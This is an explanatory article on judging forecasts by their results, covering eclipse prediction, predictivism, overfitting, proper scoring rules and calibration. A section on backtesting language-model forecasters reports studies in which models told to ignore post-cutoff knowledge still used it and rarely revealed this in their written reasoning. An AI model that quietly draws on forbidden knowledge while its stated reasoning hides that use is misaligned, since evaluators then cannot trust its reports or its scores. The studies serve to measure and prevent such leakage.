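# Judging forecasts by their results: calibration, scoring and track records where causes are not understood

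## Predicting well without knowing why

Forecast evaluation judges a forecasting method by comparing its predictions with what then happened. Meteorologists do this daily, and economists, epidemiologists and bookmakers have their own versions. The comparison does not depend on why a prediction came true, so it works the same way whether the forecaster used a physical theory, a table of past cases or a computer program that nobody can interpret. This makes it attractive in fields where people disagree about causes or don't know them. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have long argued over how much good results can show in such fields.

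### Eclipses in Babylon and Ionia

Eclipse prediction is the classic case of forecasting without explanation. Over the last seven centuries BC, astronomers in Babylon recorded lunar and solar eclipses on clay tablets. They found that eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years, a period astronomers now call the saros. They forecast each year's lunar eclipses by looking up those of 18 years earlier. *Analyzing shell structure from Babylonian and modern times* explains that the rule works because the moon's speed, longitude and latitude each go through almost a whole number of cycles in 223 months, so the moon returns to almost the same state.

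The saros lasts about 6,585 and a third days. In the extra third of a day the Earth turns about 116 degrees (Michael Bakich, *Astronomy* magazine, 2026), so the next solar eclipse in the sequence falls on a different part of the world. The extra time varies between about 6 and 9 hours. *Eclipse Prediction and the Length of the Saros in Babylonian Astronomy*, by Brack-Bernsen and Steele, describes two Babylonian schemes for tracking that variation with arithmetic that makes no use of shadows or orbits. One is a simple zigzag of numbers that repeats every 18 years.

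Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses well without understanding their causes. *Babylonian Predictions of Lunar and Solar Eclipse Times* (1996) compares surviving predictions with modern computation. Of 40 lunar predictions, more than half match an eclipse in which the moon entered the Earth's full shadow, and most of the rest match fainter eclipses in the outer shadow. All 61 solar predictions match an eclipse visible somewhere on Earth, though often far from Babylon. The typical timing error was just over an hour for lunar eclipses and just under two hours for solar eclipses, with no sign of improvement over the period. The comparison starts from the predictions, so it does not count any eclipses the astronomers failed to predict.

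In the sixth and fifth centuries BC, thinkers in the Greek cities of Ionia, on the coast of what is now Turkey, tried to explain the heavens. Anaximander thought the sun and moon were openings in great hoops of fire, and that an eclipse happened when an opening closed. Anaxagoras correctly attributed lunar eclipses to the Earth's shadow, though he thought unseen bodies could also block the moon. Neither account can be used to predict the date of an eclipse. In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin contrasted the Babylonians, who could forecast without understanding, with the Ionians, whose explanations predicted very little. Toulmin sympathized with the Ionians. He thought that the aim of science is understanding, and that forecasting is a craft that may or may not come with it.

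Historians of Mesopotamia have reason to dispute that ranking. Rochberg argues in *Science and Ancient Mesopotamia* that if systematic knowledge and practices such as observation, prediction and explanation make a science, then science was central to the culture of the cuneiform scribes. But Toulmin's example does not depend on who counts as a scientist. An astronomer with no physical theory could predict the time of an eclipse to within an hour or two, while a philosopher who knew the correct cause could not predict even the year.

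### Forecasts, records and fields that are hard to test

A *forecast* is a statement about an outcome that someone commits to before learning the outcome. A *probability forecast* is a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that an event will happen, such as 0.7 for rain tomorrow. One dry day does not show that the 0.7 was wrong. Only a run of such forecasts can usefully be compared with the facts, so the natural thing to judge is a *track record*, the full set of a forecaster's or method's past forecasts and their outcomes.

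The observed eclipse times on the Babylonian tablets are accurate to about half an hour, much better than the predicted times. According to the 1996 comparison, whenever the astronomers saw an eclipse, they apparently measured its time and recorded that in place of the prediction. If so, the surviving predictions are largely those nobody in Babylon could check, and historians can score them only because modern astronomers can compute where the moon was.

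A forecast is *out-of-sample* if its outcome played no part in building the method that made it. The Babylonians worked out the 223-month cycle from past eclipses, so those eclipses were bound to agree with it, but the next one could have disagreed.

A *causal model* is an account of what produces the outcomes and of what would happen if something were different. Someone who knows that the Earth's shadow darkens the moon can work out how often eclipses would occur if the moon's orbit had a steeper tilt, which the saros table doesn't show.

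A field can be hard to test for three reasons. Experiments may be impossible, because nobody can move the moon or rerun a country's last decade with a different interest rate. Outcomes may be few. The United States held only 60 presidential elections between 1788 and 2024, and no two states have ever had a nuclear exchange. Outcomes may also come late. Most of today's forecasters will not live to see whether a forecast of the sea level in 2100 was right.

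Where nobody can experiment, a causal theory cannot be put to its best test, and a track record looks like a good substitute. But where outcomes are few or late, there is little track record, or none yet. Babylonian astronomy faced only the first of these difficulties, because eclipses kept coming for centuries. This makes it an unusually favourable case for anyone who wants to do without theory.

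### The claim that results can stand in for theory

The economist Milton Friedman made the most famous case for judging theories by their predictions in his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics". He held that an economic theory should be tested by whether it correctly predicts phenomena not yet observed, and that the realism of its assumptions is not a further test. His best-known example is the expert billiard player. One can predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he solves the equations of motion before each stroke, although nobody believes that he does. Friedman thought economists may likewise treat firms as if they calculated how to maximise profit. He granted that economists can seldom run controlled experiments, but thought that ordinary experience supplies plenty of evidence, though it is harder to interpret.

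This position is more modest than it can sound. Friedman still wanted a theory, but he did not require its assumptions to be true. His "predictions" also included statements about past events that the theorist had not yet looked into, which are not forecasts in the sense above. Even so, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later Cambridge collection named after the essay, describes it as the most cited and most controversial piece of writing on method in twentieth-century economics. Some readers credit Friedman's principles with the success of economics, and others blame them for its failure. Friedman's own example illustrates the worry behind the second view, since the equations would still predict perfect shots from a player who had been up all night.

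In *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), the statistician A. Philip Dawid applied a similar idea to statistical methods. He called the approach "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". For example, an evaluator gives a method the first ten observations and has it forecast the eleventh, then adds the actual eleventh to the data and has it forecast the twelfth, and so on. The evaluator judges the method only by the quality of these forecasts.

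A more common check is cross-validation, in which the analyst hides each part of the data in turn and predicts it from the rest. Monday's data can therefore help to predict Tuesday's, and vice versa. In *Prequential Analysis*, a later tutorial, Dawid points out that this cannot happen in the one-step-ahead procedure, which forecasts each observation only from earlier ones.

The procedure comes with a rule, the *prequential principle*, that a forecaster should be judged only by the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed. In *Prequential probability* (1999), Dawid and Vovk give an example of a criterion that breaks this rule. It compares each day's weather with the probability the forecaster would have given for that day at the very start, before any of the earlier days had passed. That probability depends on what the forecaster would have said after weather that never occurred, so nobody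 can recover it from the forecasts actually made. The principle also excludes how the forecasts were produced, so a forecaster who solves the equations of the atmosphere and one who reads from an almanac get the same mark if they give the same probabilities every day. Dawid and Vovk prove that many familiar statistical tests remain valid under this restriction.

Judging forecasts by their results is hard to fault as a way to score past forecasts, but it may not show whom to trust next. If a physicist and an almanac reader have made the same forecasts so far, they have equal scores. When they first disagree, those scores give no reason to prefer either forecast.

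In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Leo Breiman, another statistician, applied the argument to his own profession, which he divided into two cultures. In the first, the analyst assumes that a random process of a given form, a "data model", generated the data. For example, blood pressure might rise in a straight line with age, plus some noise. In the second, the analyst treats the mechanism as unknown and searches for any algorithm that predicts well from the inputs. Breiman argued that statisticians had relied almost exclusively on data models, which had led to irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions. He advised pursuing predictive accuracy first and trying to understand why afterwards.

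Breiman argued that many different models often fit the same data equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. When this happens, an analyst cannot infer from a good fit which model, if any, describes the process that produced the data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) notes that an analyst who never claimed to describe that process loses nothing. But having many good models also leaves room to choose one that people can read, and the paper recommends interpretable models over Breiman's black boxes even for prediction.

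Other statisticians objected at once. *Breiman's "Two Cultures" Revisited and Reconciled* (2020) cites David Cox and Emanuel Parzen as arguing that a method without an explicit model of how the data arose is less useful for scientific investigation, however well it predicts. Breiman himself gave the algorithms an F for interpretability.

*Breiman's two cultures* (2021) points out that his division also leaves out mechanistic models, which build in scientific knowledge of the particular subject. A straight line fitted to blood pressures is a data model, but it need not predict what would happen to anyone who took a pill. So even if Breiman's case against data models succeeds completely, it is not by itself a case against causal models.

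### Why the truer model can predict worse

It is natural to suppose that explanation and prediction must converge in the end, since whoever has the true model should also have the best forecasts. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows why this is wrong for finite data. She defines explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal hypotheses, and predictive modelling as the use of any model or algorithm to predict new observations. The expected squared error of a prediction is then the sum of three quantities:

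expected error = noise in the outcome + bias² + variance of the estimate

Bias is the error that comes from having the wrong model, and variance is the error that comes from estimating the model from a limited sample. A researcher who wants to explain something tries to remove bias, while a forecaster tries to minimize total error and will accept some bias in exchange for a larger reduction in variance.

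Suppose that two causes affect an outcome. By a result that Shmueli takes from Wu, Harris and McAuley, leaving out the second cause gives better predictions on average whenever the noise variance exceeds the product of two quantities: the square of that cause's effect, and the sum over the sample of the squared variation in that cause that the first does not account for. If the noise variance is 100, the effect is 1 and the squared leftover variation averages 4 per case, the false model, which omits the second cause, predicts better on average for any sample of fewer than 25 cases. With so little data, an estimate of the small effect is so imprecise that treating the effect as zero adds less error.

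Explanation and prediction can also require different information for more mundane reasons. Today's oil price may help explain today's air fares, but using that relationship to forecast next year's fares requires a forecast of next year's oil price. The Netflix Prize is one of Shmueli's examples of the difference. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars for predictions of customers' film ratings at least 10% more accurate than its own. A team from AT&T that later shared the prize found that data on actors and directors didn't improve its predictions, although any explanation of taste would surely need such data. The team's predictions did improve when it took into account which films a customer had chosen to rate, regardless of the ratings given.

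Shmueli concludes that explanatory power and predictive power are separate qualities. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, for example, remained useful to navigators long after astronomers had rejected it. Shmueli argues that researchers should measure and report both qualities, but they often don't measure predictive power. Among 1,072 papers from two leading information-systems journals, Shmueli and a colleague found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, and only seven of those had built or tested a predictive model properly.

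### The inference from past scores to the next forecast

Most people who consult a track record want to know whether to rely on a forecast whose outcome is still open. Their reasoning, written out, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The forecaster made the past forecasts blind to their outcomes. Someone who adjusted the method until it reproduced events already on record would break this step.
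2. The forecasts scored well. This step fails if a person who knew nothing could have earned the same score, for instance by announcing every evening that there would be no eclipse.
3. The scores were not luck. A record is weak here if it is short, or if somebody picked it out of thousands because it looked good.
4. The next case is like the past ones. A change in conditions breaks this step, and so does a forecast that leads people to act and thereby alters the outcome.
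5. So the next forecast deserves trust. Even with all four premises in place, the conclusion overreaches if it claims more precision than the record has shown, as when someone relies to the minute on a method that is good to the hour.

An auditor with dated forecasts and a list of outcomes can largely check the first three premises without a theory of the subject. The record can't settle the fourth, which concerns a case not yet in it. The saros shows how this premise can fail even when the Earth and moon keep moving as they always have. Eclipses one saros apart form a series, and every series ends. The 223 months of a saros fall slightly short of a whole number of the moon's circuits from node to node, the nodes being the points where its path crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. Each eclipse in the series therefore happens at a slightly different distance from the node, and after some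 twelve to fifteen centuries the shadow misses. The last eclipses of a series are small, so a careful record-keeper might have suspected that the end was near. But the rule that whatever happened 18 years ago will happen again doesn't give a final date, which an astronomer who understood the shadow could have worked out centuries ahead.

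## Predictions made in advance and fits to known data

The first premise of that inference, that the forecaster did not know the outcomes, reflects a common intuition about evidence. The philosopher Patrick Maher isolated it in a thought experiment. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results, which look random, and predicts heads on toss 100. Another person writes down the same list of 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The second person's list gives a much better reason to bet on heads, even though the lists are identical.

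Philosophers call a result a *prediction* of a theory if it played no part in building the theory, and an *accommodation* if the theorist built the theory to fit it. Predictivism is the view that predictions support a theory more strongly than accommodations do. Maher's explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), is that success in advance is evidence of a reliable method. If someone predicted 99 coin tosses by guessing, the probability of getting them all right would be (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Such a success would therefore be harder to attribute to luck than to an ability to foresee coin tosses, implausible as that ability is. Writing down the 99 results after seeing them would be no evidence of that ability.

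### Fitting the noise

Most forecasting data contain a pattern mixed with noise. A method *overfits* when it follows the noise as well as the pattern, which makes its forecasts less accurate because the noise will be different next time. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation, which means building a theory to fit known data, is defective only when the theorist does not guard against overfitting.

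Suppose a spring stretches exactly 1 centimetre for each weight hung on it, and a coin toss decides whether each ruler reading is 1 centimetre too high or too low. One run of tosses gives these readings for one to ten weights: 2, 1, 2, 5, 4, 7, 8, 9, 8, 9. The best-fitting straight line is stretch = 0.2 + 0.96 × weights. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten adjustable numbers, so it can pass through all ten points.

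| | Straight line | Ninth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers | 2 | 10 |
| Average squared error on the ten readings | 0.99 | 0 |
| Expected squared error on new readings of the same weights | 1.01 | 2 |
| Prediction for 9.5 weights (truth: 9.5 cm) | 9.4 cm | 0.8 cm |
| Prediction for 11 weights (truth: 11 cm) | 10.8 cm | 572 cm |

The polynomial fits the old readings perfectly and does worse on everything else. For a weight in the old data, it predicts the old reading. A new reading at that weight is equally likely to match the old one or differ from it by 2 centimetres, so the squared error averages 2. Between and beyond the old points, the curve swings wildly because it has to bend sharply to pass through every old reading, including its error.

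In practice nobody knows the true law, so nobody can fill in the lower rows of such a table before the new data arrive. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a model will predict from the old data alone. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought the result into philosophy in 1994, as an exact account of why simplicity matters:

estimated predictive accuracy = log-likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the model − *k*

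The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data, and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. If the errors follow a bell curve with variance 1, the log-likelihood is minus half the sum of squared errors, plus a constant that is the same for both models. The line therefore scores −4.9 − 2 = −6.9 and the polynomial scores 0 − 10 = −10, so the line has the better score even though it fits the data less closely.

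Akaike's estimate applies to new data of the same kind as the old. It correctly ranks the two models on new measurements with one to ten weights, but it does not show that the polynomial will predict a stretch of nearly six metres when an eleventh weight is added.

### Whether timing is evidence

William Whewell and John Stuart Mill argued over predictivism in the nineteenth century, long before this analysis. Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 John Maynard Keynes gave Mill's side a better argument. He wrote that a person who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it. That reason and the data together support the hypothesis, and the timing of the proposal adds no further support. A mere guess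 also gains no support from having come first.

Some accommodations are harmless. In Hitchcock and Sober's example, Marsha measures her desk, reads 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She fitted her belief to the reading, but nobody would trust it more if she had announced it before measuring. Marc Lange changed Maher's coin example so that the 99 results strictly alternate between tails and heads. The person who watched the tosses and the person who predicted them then seem equally good guides to toss 100, because anyone can see the pattern.

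Most predictivists now accept that timing matters only as a sign of something else, such as how the theorist built the theory. Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny built her theory on the first part of the data and then predicted the rest, while Annie built hers using all of it. If both propose the same theory, or if an onlooker can compute Akaike's score for each theory, it makes no difference who predicted what. But an onlooker who knows neither the theories nor how the two scientists worked has a reason to prefer Penny's theory, because her success is evidence that she did not overfit and the onlooker has no such evidence about Annie.

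The same reasoning applies to other errors. Someone who checks 1,000 pairs of unrelated traits will find about 50 that pass the usual 5% test of significance, and can then present the best of them as a discovery. A theorist may also rescue a favourite theory with an awkward assumption without noticing how awkward it is. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, describe a scientist who secretly gathers her evidence, fits her theory to it and then publicly "predicts" the same result. Most people would call this a fraud, because she has hidden how she built the theory. Douglas and Magnus concede that timing would matter much less to someone with perfect knowledge of the theory and the evidence, but point out that scientists never have such knowledge.

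This reply is especially strong where nobody understands the causes. By Keynes's own argument, a method with no theory behind it is supported only by its fit to the data. Akaike's correction cannot be applied to an expert's hunches, because nobody can count their adjustable parts. Whether the expert already knew the outcomes may then be the only useful thing an evaluator can learn about how the forecast was made.

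### Four ways to keep outcomes out

The simplest precaution is to set part of the data aside, build the method on the rest and score it on the part set aside. The held-out data gives a fair test only once. An analyst who tries 200 versions and reports the one with the best held-out score has fitted the method to the held-out data.

Cross-validation makes better use of a small data set, but it ignores the order of events. It also fails if the analyst looks at all the data before dividing them, for example to pick the 20 most promising of 5,000 variables, because that choice already reflects the outcomes in every part. For financial data, *The New Quant* (2025) recommends a strict publication cutoff for each round of testing and a gap in time (an embargo) around the validation period.

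Step-by-step forward testing, as in Dawid's prequential procedure, is stricter because each forecast uses only earlier data. Economists usually test their forecasting models this way (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026, *Fake Date Tests*). Outcomes can still leak in through revised data. In 2002 Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer give the original figures (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*). A forward test on such a database therefore uses numbers that no investor had at the time. Outcomes can also leak in through the analyst's memory, because anyone who designs a method today and tests it on 2008 already knows that the banks failed.

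The strictest procedure is to register dated forecasts with a third party before the events happen. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) applies this to economic statistics by collecting forecasts before each official release. The quarter may be over by then, so a few officials may know the figure, but the public does not. A dishonest forecaster can still register many forecasts and publicise only the hits, so a track record has to include all of them. The main drawback is delay, because a forecast about next year takes a year to score and the method may be obsolete by then.

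### Backtests of language models

That delay is a serious problem when measuring how well a language model forecasts. A language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text, which ends at a date called the training cutoff. Developers replace their models every few months, so many researchers use a *backtest*, in which they ask the model about events that have already happened, as if from an earlier date. This gives thousands of scores at once, but the outcomes can leak into the test, mainly through the training text, the search results and the choice of questions.

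Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o whether American economic growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right for 98.0% of the quarters after 2010, but for 40% of quarters after its real training cutoff in October 2023. There were few quarters after the cutoff, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Removing names and dates did not solve the problem. Given a transcript of a furniture company's call with investors without names, numbers or dates, the model still identified the company, the quarter and the year.

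Eliseev and Seleznev tested for the same fault by changing only the date in the question. They gave models identical figures for growth, inflation and interest rates, and told them to use no other knowledge from after an early cutoff. The models made forecasts for the real date in one version and for a date well after their release in the other. A model that followed the instruction would give the same forecasts in both versions, but none of the models did.

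Other studies measure the effect on forecasting performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 477 questions from forecasting competitions to nine models. The models did much better on questions settled before their training cutoffs, and an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed only 48% of that advantage. Reading the models' written reasoning was no safeguard either, since models trained to reason at length mentioned later events in about 1% of cases yet kept a larger advantage than the others. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, a model whose training text covered those months scored 0.136, and one whose text ended in September scored 0.204.

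Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that memory of the outcomes cannot be assumed to explain all of that last difference. A model with a later cutoff also knows more about the background to recent events, which is a fair advantage. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so that no model could have seen an outcome. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061. They also prove that backtest scores alone cannot separate leakage from this kind of fair knowledge, however many questions the backtest includes.

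Zhang and Stadie measured the effect of leakage alone by training two copies of one model on text that differed only in its invented news reports about the test questions. The reports stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. One report per question improved the Brier score of the copy given the outcomes by about 0.01, and 64 reports improved it by 0.063. The gain from 64 reports was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth.

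Even a slight leak of the outcome can improve a forecast's score disproportionately, because the score squares the error. A leak that moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes *w*(2 − *w*) of the squared error. For example, a forecast of 40% made without a leak scores 0.36 if the event happens. A vague memory of the outcome that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09 and so gives three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer.

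Zhang and Stadie then looked for a sudden change in accuracy at the cutoffs of commercial models, since accuracy based on legitimate knowledge should decline gradually. They found a jump of 0.078 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Five other models showed no significant jump, though the tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05. Stated cutoffs are unreliable, and Paleka and colleagues advise treating the model's release date as the safe limit.

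Even a model with no memory of the outcome may find it by searching the web. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 settled questions and limited their searches to pages from before each question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some sites had updated an old page without changing its date, and others showed recent headlines beside an old article. A 2016 article about North Korea included a link to news of a missile launch in December 2023, which settled a question from 2021. On 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer, a model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it (lower is better). The effect across all questions would be smaller, since the researchers picked these 93 for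 their leaks.

Filters reduce the problem, but in *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of 10,000 search results still contained later facts after filtering. Deleting such pages also leaves a subtler bias in the search engine's ranking. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, pages about the city's virology institute ranked near the top. The pages may predate the cutoff, but few people outside the field would have looked for them before the pandemic.

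The third leak is in the choice of questions. In 2021 one could reasonably ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A backtest run in 2025 on settled questions could include this one only if the answer was "no", because a "yes" could not yet have been confirmed. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be deduced in this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test.

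Questions written from later news reports can give away their answers. One data set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened. Simple classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that data set.

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) built a backtest with all three leaks in mind. They set the forecast date at 1 July 2026, after the models' training cutoffs, and combined an archive of older pages with a web search. A separate model, which saw neither the questions nor the answers, checked the web pages and withheld 16% of them. The best of eight recent models scored about 0.17. The much older model in El Lahib and colleagues' experiment had scored better, at 0.108,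 with the help of leaked pages. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it suggests that a leak can improve scores more than a year of progress in the models does. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that nobody yet knows how closely even careful backtests agree with live results.

### Fixing the question in advance

Hindsight can also affect how someone decides whether a forecast came true. A commentator who says in January that the economy will weaken can decide in December that this meant growth, employment or share prices, depending on which fell. Karl Popper similarly complained that followers of Marx's theory of history and Freudian psychoanalysis could explain anything that happened.

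One of Wang and colleagues' questions asks whether the first estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the previous quarter. The Office for National Statistics release of 13 August settles it. The question has to specify the first estimate because statisticians revise their figures, sometimes by enough to change the answer. The threshold comes from a fixed rule that uses only figures published before the forecast date. Without such a rule, a question-writer who knew the result could decide the answer by moving the threshold.

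The rule for settling the question matters just as much when events are ambiguous. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of a ceasefire by the end of June, and the two sides sign a truce on 29 June that collapses within hours. If the organiser counts this as a ceasefire, the forecast has a squared error of 0.01, and if not, 0.81. An organiser who has seen the forecasts and favours one forecaster can choose between these scores, or drop the question as unclear. A rule written in advance removes that choice, for example by defining a ceasefire as seven days without fighting according to a named monitoring group.

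## How probability forecasts are scored

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a forecast probability and the actual outcome into a number. The evaluator scores each question once it is settled, then averages the scores over the track record. Lower scores are better under all the rules below, as with the Brier score, though some authors reverse the sign.

### Three common scoring rules

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950. It is (*f* − *y*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% therefore scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

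The statistician I. J. Good proposed the *logarithmic score*, or log score, two years later. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 70% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. The log score differs most from the Brier score on confident mistakes. If an event does not happen, forecasts of 99% and 99.99% have Brier scores of 0.98 and 1.00, but log scores of 4.6 and 9.2. A forecast of 100% then has an infinite log score, and the forecaster's average stays infinite however many later forecasts succeed.

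Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall, and give a whole distribution of possible values. Such a distribution contains a probability for every threshold: a 30% chance of at most 2 millimetres, say, and a 60% chance of at most 5. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores of all these threshold forecasts:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

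Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most *x*, and 1{*y* ≤ *x*} equals 1 if the actual value *y* was at most *x* and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to 2 and 6 millimetres of rain, and 3 millimetres fall. For every threshold between 2 and 6, the forecast probability is one half and the outcome is 0 or 1, so the squared error is 0.25 and the score is 4 × 0.25 = 1 millimetre. If the forecaster names a single figure, the CRPS is the size of the error, so a guess of 4 millimetres would also have scored 1 millimetre.

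In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) describe the CRPS as the most popular rule for such quantities in meteorology. One reason is that weather services often issue a forecast as a few dozen simulations of the same day. The CRPS can be applied directly to those values, while the log score first needs a smooth curve fitted to them.

### Why an honest forecast should score best

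A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other statement has a worse expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and announces *f*. The expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *f*² − 2*pf* + *p* = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when *f* = *p*, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

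The absolute error, |*f* − *y*|, has an expected value of *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*f*. This is a straight line in *f*, so its lowest point is at one end. A forecaster who believes that rain is more likely than not therefore gets the best expected score by announcing 100%, and otherwise by announcing 0%. The table gives the expected scores of someone who believes the chance is 70%.

| Announced probability | Absolute error | Brier score | Log score |
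|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Counting correct calls has a milder fault. If an evaluator checks only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%, the scoring rule is proper, because forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting a probability they don't believe. It isn't strictly proper, because 51% and 99% get the same score, so a forecaster who believes one can report the other without penalty.

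An improper rule can mislead even when no forecaster is trying to exploit it. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares five simulated forecasters who predict when an event will happen. One has the most information, so her forecasts are the best by construction. The log score and the CRPS both ranked her first, but an improper linear score ranked a habitual pessimist first. It can also be hard to tell that a rule is improper. Waghmare and Ziegel report that researchers had used two rules for survival times for years before others showed in 2022 that neither was proper.

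The economist Robin Hanson used proper scoring rules to run a prediction market. As Waghmare and Ziegel explain, anyone may replace the market's current probability with their own, and then gains or loses the resulting change in the score. With the Brier score, a trader who moves the probability from 50% to 70% gains 0.16 if the event happens and loses 0.24 if it does not. A trader who believes the probability is 70% expects to gain 0.04 from this move and nothing from exaggerating to 90%. The incentive to report honestly weakens if only the top scorer wins a prize, because a contestant who is behind may have a better chance of winning by exaggerating.

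### Calibration error, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier score of 0.214 does not show what a forecaster did well or badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate calibration error and resolution, the evaluator groups all the forecasts that stated the same probability. *Calibration error* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the frequency of events in that group, averaged over all forecasts. *Resolution* is the squared difference between the group's frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. *Uncertainty* is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus the overall frequency. It depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

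Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.2 on 40 occasions and 0.7 on another 60. The event happens on 12 of the 40 and 42 of the 60, so the observed frequencies are 0.3 and 0.7, and the overall frequency is 0.54.

- Calibration error: 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.7)² = 0.004
- Resolution: 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.54)² + 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.54)² = 0.0384
- Uncertainty: 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.2484
- Brier score: 0.004 − 0.0384 + 0.2484 = 0.214

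Someone who said 54% every time would have scored 0.2484, though only someone who knew the total in advance could have picked 54%. The forecaster improved on this score by 0.0384 by separating likely cases from unlikely ones, but lost 0.004 of that gain by saying 20% where 30% would have been right.

Raw scores from different sets of questions are not comparable because the uncertainty term varies with how often the events happen. If events happen only 5% of the time, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores 0.0475, far better than the 0.214 above, without distinguishing between cases. Evaluators therefore usually report scores relative to a baseline.

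### Perfect calibration without knowledge

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use an example to show how little calibration proves. It rains on every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster has noticed the pattern and alternates between 100% and 0%. Another says 50% every day. It rains on half the days, so the second forecaster is as perfectly calibrated as the first, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

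Foster and Hart use the term *refinement* for uncertainty minus resolution, so the Brier score is the sum of calibration error and refinement. Refinement equals the average variance of the outcomes within each group, so it is low when a forecaster groups days with similar outcomes. In the worked example it is 0.2484 − 0.0384 = 0.21. The table adds a third rain forecaster, who sees the pattern but gives overly cautious probabilities.

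| Forecast on odd and even days | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The timid forecaster is badly calibrated but still much more useful than the one who always says 50%, because anyone who learned how the timid forecaster's probabilities relate to the actual weather could plan correctly for every day.

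Patterns in real weather are weaker. Suppose rain usually lasts exactly two days, so that the day after a first wet day is wet with probability 90% and the day after a second is dry with probability 90%. A forecaster who notices this can group the days after one wet day separately from the days after two. The variance within each group is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If rain were an independent coin toss every day, no forecaster could get a Brier score below 0.25 in the long run. Foster and Hart conclude that evaluators should judge expertise by the Brier score and not by calibration alone, especially because a forecaster can guarantee good calibration while knowing nothing about the weather.

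### Reliability diagrams

Calibration matters to people who have to act on a stated probability, and evaluators usually check it with a *reliability diagram*, which plots how often events happened against the stated probability. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that events happened less often than the forecaster said.

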